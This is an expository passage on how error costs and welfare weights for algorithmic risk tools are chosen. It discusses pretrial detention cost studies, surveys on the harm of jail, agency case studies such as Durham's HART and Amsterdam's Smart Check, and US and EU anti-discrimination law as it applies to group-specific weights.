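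Rosenfeld and Xu want welfare to become a core principle of machine learning, alongside established ones such as generalisation (performing well on new cases). They stress that people respond to the rules. If a learner weights each person's errors by how much that person stands to lose, the objective looks like ordinary cost-sensitive learning. But people know their own stakes better than the planner does, and they have a reason to exaggerate them to get more accurate predictions. Error costs measure the wrong consequences if they ignore this and other responses. In one of Rosenfeld and Xu's examples, a school uses a classifier to offer extra help to students who are likely to pass an exam as a result. Some may turn the offer down, leaving places empty, while others learn to look like good candidates.

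Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to its effects on people, because those effects depend on the organisation that uses it. For example, if judges often ignore the flags, neither an equal false-positive rate nor a carefully chosen φ_g will have its intended effect. A planner can reduce this problem by measuring the harm from the decisions judges actually make.

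Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that welfare economics requires a central planner who compares different people's wellbeing. Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to be that planner. In their view, the choice of objective depends on who owns and controls the data and the algorithm, and calling the result fair can hide this. They propose recovering the welfare weights from actual decisions, much as Hu and Chen do, and using them to measure whose interests have power. A court that publishes φ_g and ψ_g makes this analysis easier, but defendants and victims still have no say in those numbers unless the law gives them one.

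## Who sets the error costs, and on what evidence?

A court that wants to publish φ_g and ψ_g needs a basis for choosing their values. Researchers have added up the consequences of detention in dollars, asked members of the public how bad each error is, and inferred error costs from past government decisions. Some public agencies have relied on their officials' judgement.

### Adding up the consequences in dollars

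Baughman (2017), in *Costs of Pretrial Detention*, compared the cost of detaining and of releasing 132,865 people arrested for felonies in the largest American counties between 1990 and 2006. For each person, Baughman estimated the chance of re-arrest before trial for 16 kinds of felony and multiplied each chance by a published estimate of what such a crime costs. The cost of release also includes missed court dates, crimes that lead to no arrest, and $9 a day for supervision. The cost of detention includes some one-off losses after 60 days, such as lost housing, and these daily amounts:

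| Item | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Lost income | $85 |
| Strain on intimate relationships | $84 |
| Running the jail | $83 |
| Welfare for the detainee's family | $30 |
| Lost federal and state tax | $22 |
| Lost freedom | $11 |
| Risk of assault in jail | $11 |
| Childcare | $5 |

The total is $331 a day, though the formulas printed beside these figures give only about $288, mainly because the one for relationships comes to $48. Lost income and lost tax partly count the same money twice, since the tax comes out of the income. But the list leaves out lower earnings after release, although Baughman cites evidence that serving time cuts men's annual earnings by 40%.

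The value of freedom makes up about 3% of the total. The $11 comes from a study of bail in Philadelphia, which inferred from defendants' decisions to post bail that a typical defendant would pay about $1,000 for 90 days of freedom. This figure partly measures how poor defendants are, because people with little money can't pay much to stay out of jail, however badly they want to.

Detention cost $40,300 on average, and release cost $19,500. Judges had detained 38% of the defendants, and Baughman found that detention was cheaper for 31%. The judges therefore detained close to the right number of people, but they often detained the wrong ones. About 19% of all defendants were in jail when release would have been cheaper, and about 12% were free when detention would have been.

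Baughman estimates that even a crude rule, which detains only people aged 24 or under who are arrested for violent felonies, would save $78 billion. It would detain 10% of defendants, down from 38%. The article describes this as 28% fewer detentions, but it is a drop of 28 percentage points, or nearly three quarters of all detentions.

These results depend heavily on what a crime is assumed to cost. Baughman gives a low and a high estimate for each type of crime, such as $12,523 and $364,898 for robbery. As in the rule of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the threshold for detaining someone is the cost of detention divided by the cost of the crime it would prevent. Sixty days in jail at $331 a day cost about $19,900. With the high estimate, a court should detain anyone who has more than a 5% chance of committing a robbery during those 60 days. With the low estimate, it should never detain anyone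 to prevent a single robbery, because the jail stay costs more than the crime.

Baughman acknowledges that judges may have known things the data don't record, such as a threat made at a hearing. If judges used that knowledge to detain the most dangerous people, the estimates understate the risk of releasing those people. Baughman also doesn't vary the costs by race, whereas Babii and colleagues did for Florida.

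### Asking people which harm they would rather suffer

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson compare jail directly with crime instead of using dollar values. They first asked people to think about what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. Then they asked them to choose between options such as a month in jail and a burglary, and changed the length of the jail stay according to the answer. Finally, they asked how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

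Respondents had to imagine both harms happening to themselves. Stevenson explains in the UVA Law podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7* that this was because many people would have assumed a stranger facing jail had done something bad, and cared less about the suffering.

The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. In Baughman's main table of crime costs, a burglary costs $7,175, a robbery $48,589 and an aggravated assault $126,585. By those figures, a day in jail harms the detainee by about $4,200 to $16,200, compared with Baughman's $11 for lost freedom. The comparison is rough because the crime figures include police and court costs, but those costs can't explain a difference of several hundred times.

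The survey implies very high thresholds. Only 2.5% of people in the highest risk group of COMPAS, the tool used in Broward County, are arrested for a violent offence within a month. The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson's own summary of the study, calculates that jailing 200 such people for a month would prevent about five violent crimes. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, the policy does 40 times as much harm as it prevents. A planner could defend it on these grounds only by counting a detainee's suffering at one fortieth of a victim's.

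Stevenson and Mayson suspect that the present system discounts detainees' suffering, partly because detainees are disproportionately Black, brown and poor. They argue that the law does not allow a discount, because it forbids punishment before trial.

People disagreed enormously, which the median does not show. The middle column below comes from the study's results as reproduced in Carter's (2021) blog post, *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*. The last column is calculated from the middle one, assuming that the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length.

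| Percentile of respondents | Jail time as bad as a serious assault | Risk of assault that justifies a month in jail |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 day | no risk is high enough |
| 25th | 5 days | no risk is high enough |
| 50th | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th | 6 months | 17% |
| 90th | 3.5 years | 2.4% |

A respondent at the 90th percentile would barely approve of detaining the COMPAS high-risk group, and most others would strongly oppose it. A court that uses the median gives each respondent one vote, however strong their views. The mean would be far higher than the median, because a few respondents would accept years in jail to avoid an assault.

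Bambauer and Roth (2021) used a similar survey to study punishment after conviction. Their first results support the view that sentences for some crimes are grossly out of proportion to the harm the crimes cause.

### How many guilty people should go free?

An older line of research concerns errors at trial. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then φ is 10, ψ is 1, and a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

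Most Americans don't think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In *Error Aversions and Due Process*, Garrett and Mitchell (2023) surveyed more than 12,000 people and found that a majority considered the two errors equally bad, while a sizeable minority thought wrongful acquittals were worse. Uhl (2023), writing in Germany, reports in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* that the public in many countries increasingly puts punishing the guilty ahead of protecting the innocent.

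Taken literally, equal error costs imply that juries should convict anyone who is more likely guilty than not. Probably few of these respondents want that. They may never have connected a general statement about errors with the probability at which a jury should convict. They were also asked about errors that happen to other people, which Stevenson and Mayson avoided asking. People who dread a month in jail for themselves may not see it as a serious wrong when it happens to a stranger accused of a crime.

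Blackstone's ratio can also refer to the number of errors rather than how bad each one is. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) warns against inferring a 91% threshold from a ratio of this kind. Suppose a court with that threshold convicts 100 defendants who each have a 95% probability of guilt and acquits 10 who each have an 80% probability. On average, it convicts 5 innocent people and frees 8 guilty ones. If the second group had 100 defendants instead of 10, the court would free 80 guilty people and still convict 5 innocent ones. The ratio of errors would rise from 1.6 to 16, even though the threshold stayed at 91%.

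### Inferring preferences from past policy

Governments rarely state how much they value different people, but their decisions give some evidence of it. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. Officials ranked households within poor communities by a poverty score.

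A high rank can mean that a household would benefit a lot from the money or that the policy favours such households whatever the benefit. To separate the two, Björkegren and colleagues needed to know how much each kind of household gained. The programme made this possible by starting in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and leaving another 186 until 2000. The method has two steps:

1. Use the random rollout to estimate how much the programme changes each household's consumption, children's health and school attendance.
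2. Find the welfare weights, and the values placed on health and schooling, that make the observed ranking most likely if officials ranked households by their weighted gains.

As with Hu and Chen's loan applicants, if two households have the same rank, the one that gains more must have the smaller weight. PROGRESA ranked indigenous households 47% higher than otherwise similar ones, but they gained so much more from the programme that the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7% lower. An observer who looked only at who got the money would have wrongly inferred a higher weight. Equal weights would have put indigenous households even further up the list.

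The estimates for other values were much less reliable. The best estimate for child health implied that the policy counted an extra sick day as a benefit, though the uncertainty was large enough to include a sensible value. A new poverty score introduced in 2003 implied about the same weight for indigenous households as for everyone else.

Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 315 Mexican residents in 2021. The residents' stated weights for different kinds of household were broadly similar to those implied by the policy, but the residents cared much more about children's health and schooling.

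The implied weights may not match anyone's actual values. Officials may have been wrong about who would benefit, or may have cared about outcomes that the researchers left out. Björkegren and colleagues present the method mainly as an audit, which lets officials see the weights a policy implies and change the policy in response.

That is also the safest way to use it for error costs. This method measures people's gains, which Hu and Chen's method assumes, but it needs an experiment that includes people who would normally be ineligible. In bail, that would mean releasing some defendants whom judges consider dangerous. If judges have discounted the suffering of Black detainees, costs inferred from their decisions will contain the same discount, and a classifier trained with those costs will repeat it.

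### Asking about one programme

People may find it easier to compare concrete outcomes than to name a cost ratio. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach to deciding who gets free rides to court. A defendant who misses a court date can end up in jail, so a public defender's office might pay for rides. The cheapest way to prevent missed court dates is to favour people who live near the courthouse.

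In Santa Clara County, California, offering clients rides to court under a policy that prevents the most missed dates per dollar would put Vietnamese clients at a disadvantage, because they tend to live further from the courthouse. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records from 22,283 cases to estimate who would miss court, and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and always gets the client there. With a budget of $80,000, this policy would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

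They then polled 136 Americans about an imaginary county with equal numbers of Black and white residents, in which Black residents live farther from the courthouse. Respondents saw a range of policies, each with the share of rides that would go to Black clients and the number of people who would avoid jail. The vast majority gave up at least some efficiency to provide more rides to Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party.

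An analyst can turn such a choice into a number. Suppose one policy gets 100 more people to court and leaves a 30-point gap between the groups' shares of rides, while another gets 96 more people to court and leaves a 10-point gap. Someone who prefers the second policy considers closing 20 points of the gap worth at least 4 court appearances, or at least 0.2 per point. More comparisons would narrow down the number.

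Chohlas-Wood and colleagues set the penalty in their Santa Clara simulations themselves, rather than taking it from the poll. They describe its level as a mild preference for equal spending. With one learning method, the penalty reduced the shortfall in spending on Vietnamese clients, relative to the average of $5, from $3.36 to $2.21. No agency has yet run the programme they simulated.

Asking about a specific programme also lets the survey's designers choose the options. Respondents could only decide how to divide the rides. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that discouraging judges from ordering arrests after a missed court date might keep more people out of jail than any division of rides.

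### What happens when the cost ratio doubles

The methods above can produce cost ratios that differ by much more than a factor of two, but even doubling the ratio changes the detention threshold a lot. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it is eight times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%.

In Baughman's data, only 10% of defendants have more than a 20% chance of re-arrest for a felony before trial, but nearly half have more than an 11% chance. Doubling the ratio from 4 to 8 would lower the threshold from 20% to 11%, and so raise the share of defendants in jail from 10% to nearly half. Doubling it again, to 16, would lower the threshold to 6% and put about three quarters of them in jail. The effect is so large because most defendants' risks lie between 6% and 20%. A court should therefore calculate how many people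 each plausible ratio would detain before choosing one.

### Three agencies that chose costs

For *Forecasting Murder within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2009), Berk, Sherman and colleagues worked with Philadelphia's probation and parole department. They used more than 60,000 cases to predict who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Only about one person in a hundred was, so a model that ignored error costs could be right about 99% of the time by flagging nobody.

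The department decided that missing such a person was ten times as bad as flagging someone needlessly, and applied the same ratio to every group. The researchers built this ratio into a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of past cases. Drawing more of the rare violent cases into each sample has much the same effect as giving them larger training weights.

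If the ratio measures how bad each error is, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Out of every eleven people just above it, about ten would never face such a charge. That may be acceptable when a flag leads to closer supervision and extra services, but the same ratio would be much harder to defend if a flag led to jail. Berk's work also tends to treat the ratio as one of error counts, adjusting the forest until there are about ten needless flags for each missed case. As with Blackstone's ratio, a ratio of counts does not determine the threshold, so officials need to know whether they are agreeing to a ratio of harms or of counts.

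Police in Durham, England, used a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It sorted people in custody into three groups by whether they were likely to commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none within two years. People in the middle group could be eligible for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) describe the design in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models*. The force deliberately treated underestimating someone's risk as worse than overestimating it, and applied the same error costs to everyone.

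With three risk groups, there are six possible errors, and each can have its own cost. HART was designed to avoid underestimating risk, even if that meant more overestimates. A person whose risk was overestimated could lose a chance to avoid prosecution. On later cases, HART was right about 63% of the time. Critics objected to its use of postcodes, which can put people from poor areas in a higher risk group even when the error costs are equal. Durham stopped using the tool in 2020.

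Of the three cities, only Amsterdam used weights to treat groups differently. Its Smart Check model was meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation, so a false positive meant needlessly investigating someone who needed money. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation, recounts the model's history. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants.

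The city's team responded by giving less weight in training to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. This is equivalent to lowering the error cost ψ for non-Western applicants and raising it for Western applicants. Cutting ψ from 1 to 0.8 while φ stays at 1, for example, raises the threshold for an investigation from 50% to 56%. The team chose the weights because they made the rates of wrongful flags about equal in the test data. Nobody at the city had concluded that an error by a non-Western applicant did less harm.

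When the city then tried the model on real applications, it was biased in a new way, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It also did not clearly outperform the city's caseworkers. Amsterdam ended the project in 2023 after the pilot. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, in which case weights that balanced the errors in one population would not balance them in the other.

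### Should the costs differ by group?

The strongest argument for setting different error costs for different groups is that the same error harms members of one group more. Stevenson and Mayson's survey gives little support for this when the groups are defined by race. Their respondents' answers were very similar across race, gender and social class, and people with experience of jail or crime answered nearly the same way as everyone else. If a month in jail does about the same harm to Black and white defendants, φ should be about the same for both groups.

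But the survey asked everyone to imagine the same jail stay, and a real stay can leave one defendant without a job or an apartment while another has savings and an understanding employer. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, a study of one county in New Mexico, cites research suggesting that the costs of detention fall unequally along racial and class lines. For instance, setting a higher φ for single parents would protect them whatever their race, and more people would be protected in groups where single parents are more common.

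Measuring harm in dollars can understate the harm of jailing poor people. Baughman adjusts lost income to the area where the defendant lives. In a county with half the average income, a day in jail costs $288 instead of $331. The probability of an aggravated assault needed to justify a 60-day detention then falls from 16% to 14%, so a court would detain people from the poorer county more readily. A planner who rejects that result can give more weight to losses suffered by poor people, or measure harm in days of jail, as Stevenson and Mayson do.

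A planner might also raise φ for a group that the state has treated unjustly in the past. If police and courts have jailed too many of its members for decades, the state arguably owes them more protection from needless detention. But a higher φ benefits defendants near the threshold, who may not be the people who suffered most, and the victims of the added crimes may belong to the same group. The past injustice also doesn't determine how large φ should be, and neither surveys nor cost accounts can settle how much compensation is right.

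If the injustice is that judges give too little weight to the suffering of Black detainees, as Stevenson argues, using the same φ for everyone already corrects it. A higher φ for Black detainees goes further and needs its own justification. The poll on rides to court suggests that many Americans would accept some loss of efficiency for racial balance, but it asked about a benefit, and their answers might be different if racial balance meant more crime.

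Finally, a planner may want equal error rates and choose whatever costs produce them. That goal is legitimate, but Amsterdam's experience suggests that such costs may not carry over to new cases. An agency that sets its weights this way should publish the target rate along with the weights, and recheck the error rates whenever the population it makes decisions about changes.

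## What if the law forbids the classifier to use group membership?

To apply a different threshold to each group, a court must know each defendant's group. In many settings the law prohibits using this information, at least for race and sex. The designer can leave group membership out of the decision but still use it in training, by weighting each past case according to the person's group. The finished classifier uses only the other characteristics. A stricter design leaves group membership out of training too, so the error costs can't differ by group.

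### The best rule when the group is hidden

Let z be everything the classifier may use, η_g(z) the risk for members of group g with those characteristics, and P(g|z) the share of people with those characteristics who belong to group g. The classifier has to make the same decision for everyone with the same z. Flagging them produces an average loss of Σ P(g|z)φ_g(1 − η_g(z)), and leaving them unflagged produces Σ P(g|z)ψ_gη_g(z), where both sums run over the groups. The best rule is therefore to flag when

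Σ P(g|z)ψ_gη_g(z) > Σ P(g|z)φ_g(1 − η_g(z)).

Suppose 100 defendants have the same z. Sixty belong to group 0 and have a risk of 0.6, and 40 belong to group 1 and have a risk of 0.4. If all error costs are 1, detaining everyone leads to 24 needless detentions in each group, a loss of 48. Releasing everyone leads to 36 missed reoffenders in group 0 and 16 in group 1, a loss of 52, so detention has the lower loss. If the planner doubles both of group 1's error costs, the loss is 24 + 48 = 72 for detention and 36 + 32 = 68 for release, so release has the lower loss.

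| | All costs equal | Group 1's costs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Group used in the decision | detain group 0, release group 1: loss 40 | same decisions: loss 56 |
| Group used only in the training weights | detain everyone: loss 48 | release everyone: loss 68 |
| Group not used | detain everyone: loss 48 | detain everyone: loss 72 |

Doubling both of group 1's error costs gives the group a welfare weight of 2, which cancels when the classifier can use group membership. Here the weight changes the decision for all 100 people from detention to release, because the two groups would be better served by different decisions. The decision switches at a weight of 1.5. If both groups had the same risk given z, a weight applied to both costs would cancel here too.

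A flexible learner trained with the group-specific weights learns this rule by itself. With the logistic loss, its ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of the left-hand sum to the right-hand sum. In the example with doubled costs, this score is log(68/72), just below zero, so the classifier releases.

Predicting risk first and applying the costs afterwards becomes harder. A risk model that doesn't use group membership gives these 100 people a risk of 52%, the same as it would give 100 people from group 0 of whom 52 reoffend. With group 1's costs doubled, the court should release everyone in the mixed set and detain everyone in the group 0 set, and no single threshold on predicted risk does both. Rambachan and colleagues' equity irrelevance result doesn't help here because their planner can use group membership in the decision. An analyst could still estimate P(g|z) and each group's risk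 separately and then compare the two sums, but the court would then be running software that estimates every defendant's race.

### What happens within each group

Weighted training uses the same guess about race but doesn't output it. Suppose that φ_1 is 2, the other three costs are 1, and the risk given z is the same in both groups. If q is the share of people with characteristics z who belong to group 1, the best threshold is (1 + q)/(2 + q). The threshold is 52% in a neighbourhood where group 1 makes up 10% of defendants, and 66% in one where it makes up 90%.

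Suppose two defendants each have a risk of 60%. One belongs to group 1 and lives in the first neighbourhood, and the other belongs to group 0 and lives in the second. The court detains the member of the group it meant to protect and releases the other.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) studied this side effect in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* They looked at what they call disparate learning processes, methods that use the group during training to equalise selection rates but hide it from the finished classifier. These methods use constraints or penalties instead of error costs, but they also have to work through characteristics correlated with the group.

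Lipton and colleagues' simplest example is a simulated employer with 2,000 past applicants, half of them women. The employer hired on work experience alone, and almost everyone with 12 years or more got a job. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. The data also include hair length, which did not affect hiring but is greater on average among women. When Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier to equalise hiring rates, it hired women at 105% of the rate for men, partly by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it hired several long-haired men who would not have been hired on experience alone.

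No real employer would include hair length, but ordinary records contain weaker clues of the same kind. Lipton and colleagues also used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining characteristics, such as country of origin and field of interest, revealed little about sex, and a model that predicted sex from them had an AUC of only 0.59. Even so, the applicants who gained from the correction tended to be those whose records resembled women's. The correction moved 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women.

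*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the corrected classifier favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This puts women who want to enter machine learning at a disadvantage, which over time would strengthen the pattern the correction was supposed to weaken.

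These reversals disappear if the other characteristics reveal the group completely, because a flexible learner can then infer group membership and in effect apply a separate threshold to each group. Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives designers a perverse incentive to add data that predict a person's group. Adding such data can improve the trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates, even if the data don't help predict the outcome.

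### How much accuracy is lost

Suppose an employer has decided what share of men and what share of women to hire. The most accurate way to meet those shares is to hire the people with the highest predicted probability of success in each group, which requires a separate threshold for each. A classifier that can't use group membership can at best make the same choices. Lipton and colleagues prove this and compare the two approaches on public data. The table shows each classifier's selection rate for the protected group as a percentage of its rate for everyone else. The researchers set the group thresholds in the last column to match the accuracy of the classifier in the column before it.

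| Prediction (protected group) | No correction | Group used only in training | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing (married people) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default (women) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves (married people) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves (married people) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Another advantage of group thresholds is that the designer can make sure they don't hurt anyone they are meant to help. If a university lowered the threshold for women and left the one for men unchanged, every woman it would otherwise have admitted would still get in.

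The table probably exaggerates the harm from hiding group membership from the classifier, because it tests only one training method, which relies on an approximation. On the credit data, that method made selection rates slightly less equal and reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. A better algorithm with the same information should avoid at least one of these problems.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, isolate the loss that no algorithm can avoid. They mainly study equality of opportunity, which requires that people who have the outcome be equally likely to be flagged in both groups. Their method adjusts the decisions of any trained model to keep the gap between the groups below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee holds for any amount of data and any population. The methods of Zeng and colleagues, which exceeded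 their limit on the COMPAS records, lack such a guarantee.

In Hou and Zhang's formula, the adjustment for each person depends on how confidently their other characteristics predict their group. Suppose half the population has the outcome, and these people are split equally between the two groups. If the classifier can use group membership, a penalty λ on the gap changes the value of flagging a person who has the outcome by 4λ. If the other characteristics indicate only a 60% chance that such a person belongs to group 1, the change is (0.6 − 0.4)λ/0.25 = 0.8λ, a fifth as much. To close the same gap, the designer has to raise λ and distort more decisions. Hou and Zhang find that a very strict limit on the gap can leave a group-blind classifier with no useful predictive power.

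A planner who sets φ_g and ψ_g directly faces a form of the same difficulty. The costs stay fixed, but they influence decisions less as group membership becomes harder to guess. In the neighbourhood example, if group 1 made up 30% of defendants everywhere, the threshold would be 57% for everyone, and doubling φ_1 would give members of group 1 no more protection than anyone else.

### What American law prohibits

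American anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, either openly on the basis of a protected characteristic or through a stand-in for one. Disparate impact covers rules that are neutral on paper but disadvantage one group without good reason. An employer risks a disparate treatment claim if it sets a separate threshold for each race, and a disparate impact claim if it uses one threshold for everyone and the selection rates differ.

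The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution is the main limit on public bodies, including courts that decide on bail. It prohibits intentional discrimination, but not unequal results alone. When race plays a role in a government decision, judges apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling purpose and use race no more than that purpose requires. Few policies survive this test. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

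The reasoning in that case, though it wasn't about bail, is a serious obstacle to using the model from the Florida experiment by Babii and colleagues, where race affects both the error costs and the predictions. A court that adopted the model would be using race to decide whom to jail. The same objection applies to a plug-in rule with racial thresholds, and even to a model that uses race only to predict more accurately.

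In employment, the central statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court read disparate-impact liability into it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about an employer that required a high school diploma and a test score that had little to do with the job. Congress wrote the standard into the statute in 1991. The worker now has to show first that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

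The 1991 law also prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring algorithm counts as an employment test, this rules out the group thresholds that Lipton and colleagues found most accurate. It is less clear whether the ban covers training weights, which affect how the employer builds the test but don't alter its results afterwards.

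The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. It makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can set up for people who would otherwise probably be refused credit or get worse terms. Lenders could limit such a programme to people who shared a protected characteristic, which was the closest American credit law came to letting them treat a needless refusal as worse for one group than for another.

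### What federal agencies have changed since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did the same for credit. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act doesn't authorise claims based on effects alone, reversing a position that regulators had held since 1977. One of the bureau's reasons is its concern that lenders who want to avoid liability will consider race and other protected characteristics when they design their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many commenters argued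 that the old standard was especially important now that lenders use artificial intelligence.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and put new restrictions on special purpose credit programmes, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August, seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's rule on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

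For employment, the most important document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In June 2026, the office told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests were unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The office would let an employer defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines contain the 80% rule for selection rates that Menon and Williamson translated into error costs.

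Other agencies took similar steps over the summer. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to take race into account (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

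These changes have not abolished disparate-impact liability. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind the courts. Workers can still sue under Title VII and state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer whose algorithm selects few Black applicants can therefore still lose a lawsuit, although the federal government is now unlikely to bring it. If the employer uses race to correct the disparity, it may have to defend the correction as well.

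### Are group-specific training weights unequal treatment?

The case for allowing the weights is that the finished classifier gives the same decision to any two people with the same record. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and neither changes their score. The designer uses group membership only during training, to decide how much weight to give each past case.

Supporters can also appeal to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII because the department lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. On one reading, the mistake was to discard results after people had earned them, and an employer remains free to design a fairer test beforehand.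 Lipton and colleagues say that training with a hidden group fits this reading well, although they criticise the method on other grounds.

Title VII itself offers some support for allowing reweighting. At the third step of a disparate-impact case, a worker can point to an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity, and a reweighted classifier might qualify. It would be odd for the statute to penalise an employer for refusing a practice that it also prohibits.

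On the other side, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral act is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A planner who raises φ_1 to equalize the false-positive rates of Black and white defendants has that purpose and has usually documented it. Training weights are also less neutral than most of the acts this argument applies to, because the code assigns different weights by race to past cases with identical records and outcomes.

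Lipton and colleagues make a similar objection on technical grounds. If the other characteristics fully reveal a person's group, a classifier that infers the group from them should be no less legally suspect than one that uses group membership openly. If they reveal it only partly, the classifier acts on a guess about the person's group, as in the neighbourhood example.

The technical objection seems right, because hiding the group from the finished classifier changes who benefits from the weights but doesn't make the decisions independent of race. But the Office of Legal Counsel's argument from purpose applies to much more than training weights. In Jabri's study of Broward County, neighbourhood data barely improved the predictions and widened the racial gaps. A court that dropped those data to narrow the gaps would also be acting on a racial purpose, and on the office's reading it would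 be discriminating against white defendants.

The Supreme Court hasn't settled how far the argument from purpose goes. For its claim about race-neutral acts, the office cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 ruling on an electoral map, under which strict scrutiny applies if race played a role in a government decision. It also cites Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to the admissions policy of a selective public high school in Virginia. A dissent isn't binding, and the refusal left in place a lower court's decision that upheld the policy.

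None of these cases involved training weights. *Griggs* was about a diploma requirement and a test, *Ricci* about an exam, and the 2023 ruling about admissions officers who considered each applicant's race. A judge could see the weights as a way of designing a better exam or as points added to some people's scores, and the outcome would largely depend on which. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, as the CFPB acknowledges.

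Rules against using group membership could change if regulators had better access to algorithms. Rambachan and colleagues, who treat the regulation of private firms as a welfare problem, conclude that firms should be free to use any predictive characteristic if they have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule.

For now, an American agency takes the least legal risk by basing its error costs on circumstances that change how much harm an error does, such as single parenthood. It can use these costs in a plug-in rule without knowing or guessing anyone's race. It would still need to show that it chose the circumstances because of the harm, since choosing them for their effect on the racial balance would invite the same objection as the weights.

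### Sensitive data in the European Union

European law restricts which group data the designer may have in the first place. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A designer who can't record anyone's ethnic origin can't use it to compute weights or to check whether error rates differ between ethnic groups. Sex, age and nationality aren't special categories, although nationality, which Amsterdam used for its weights, can reveal ethnic origin.

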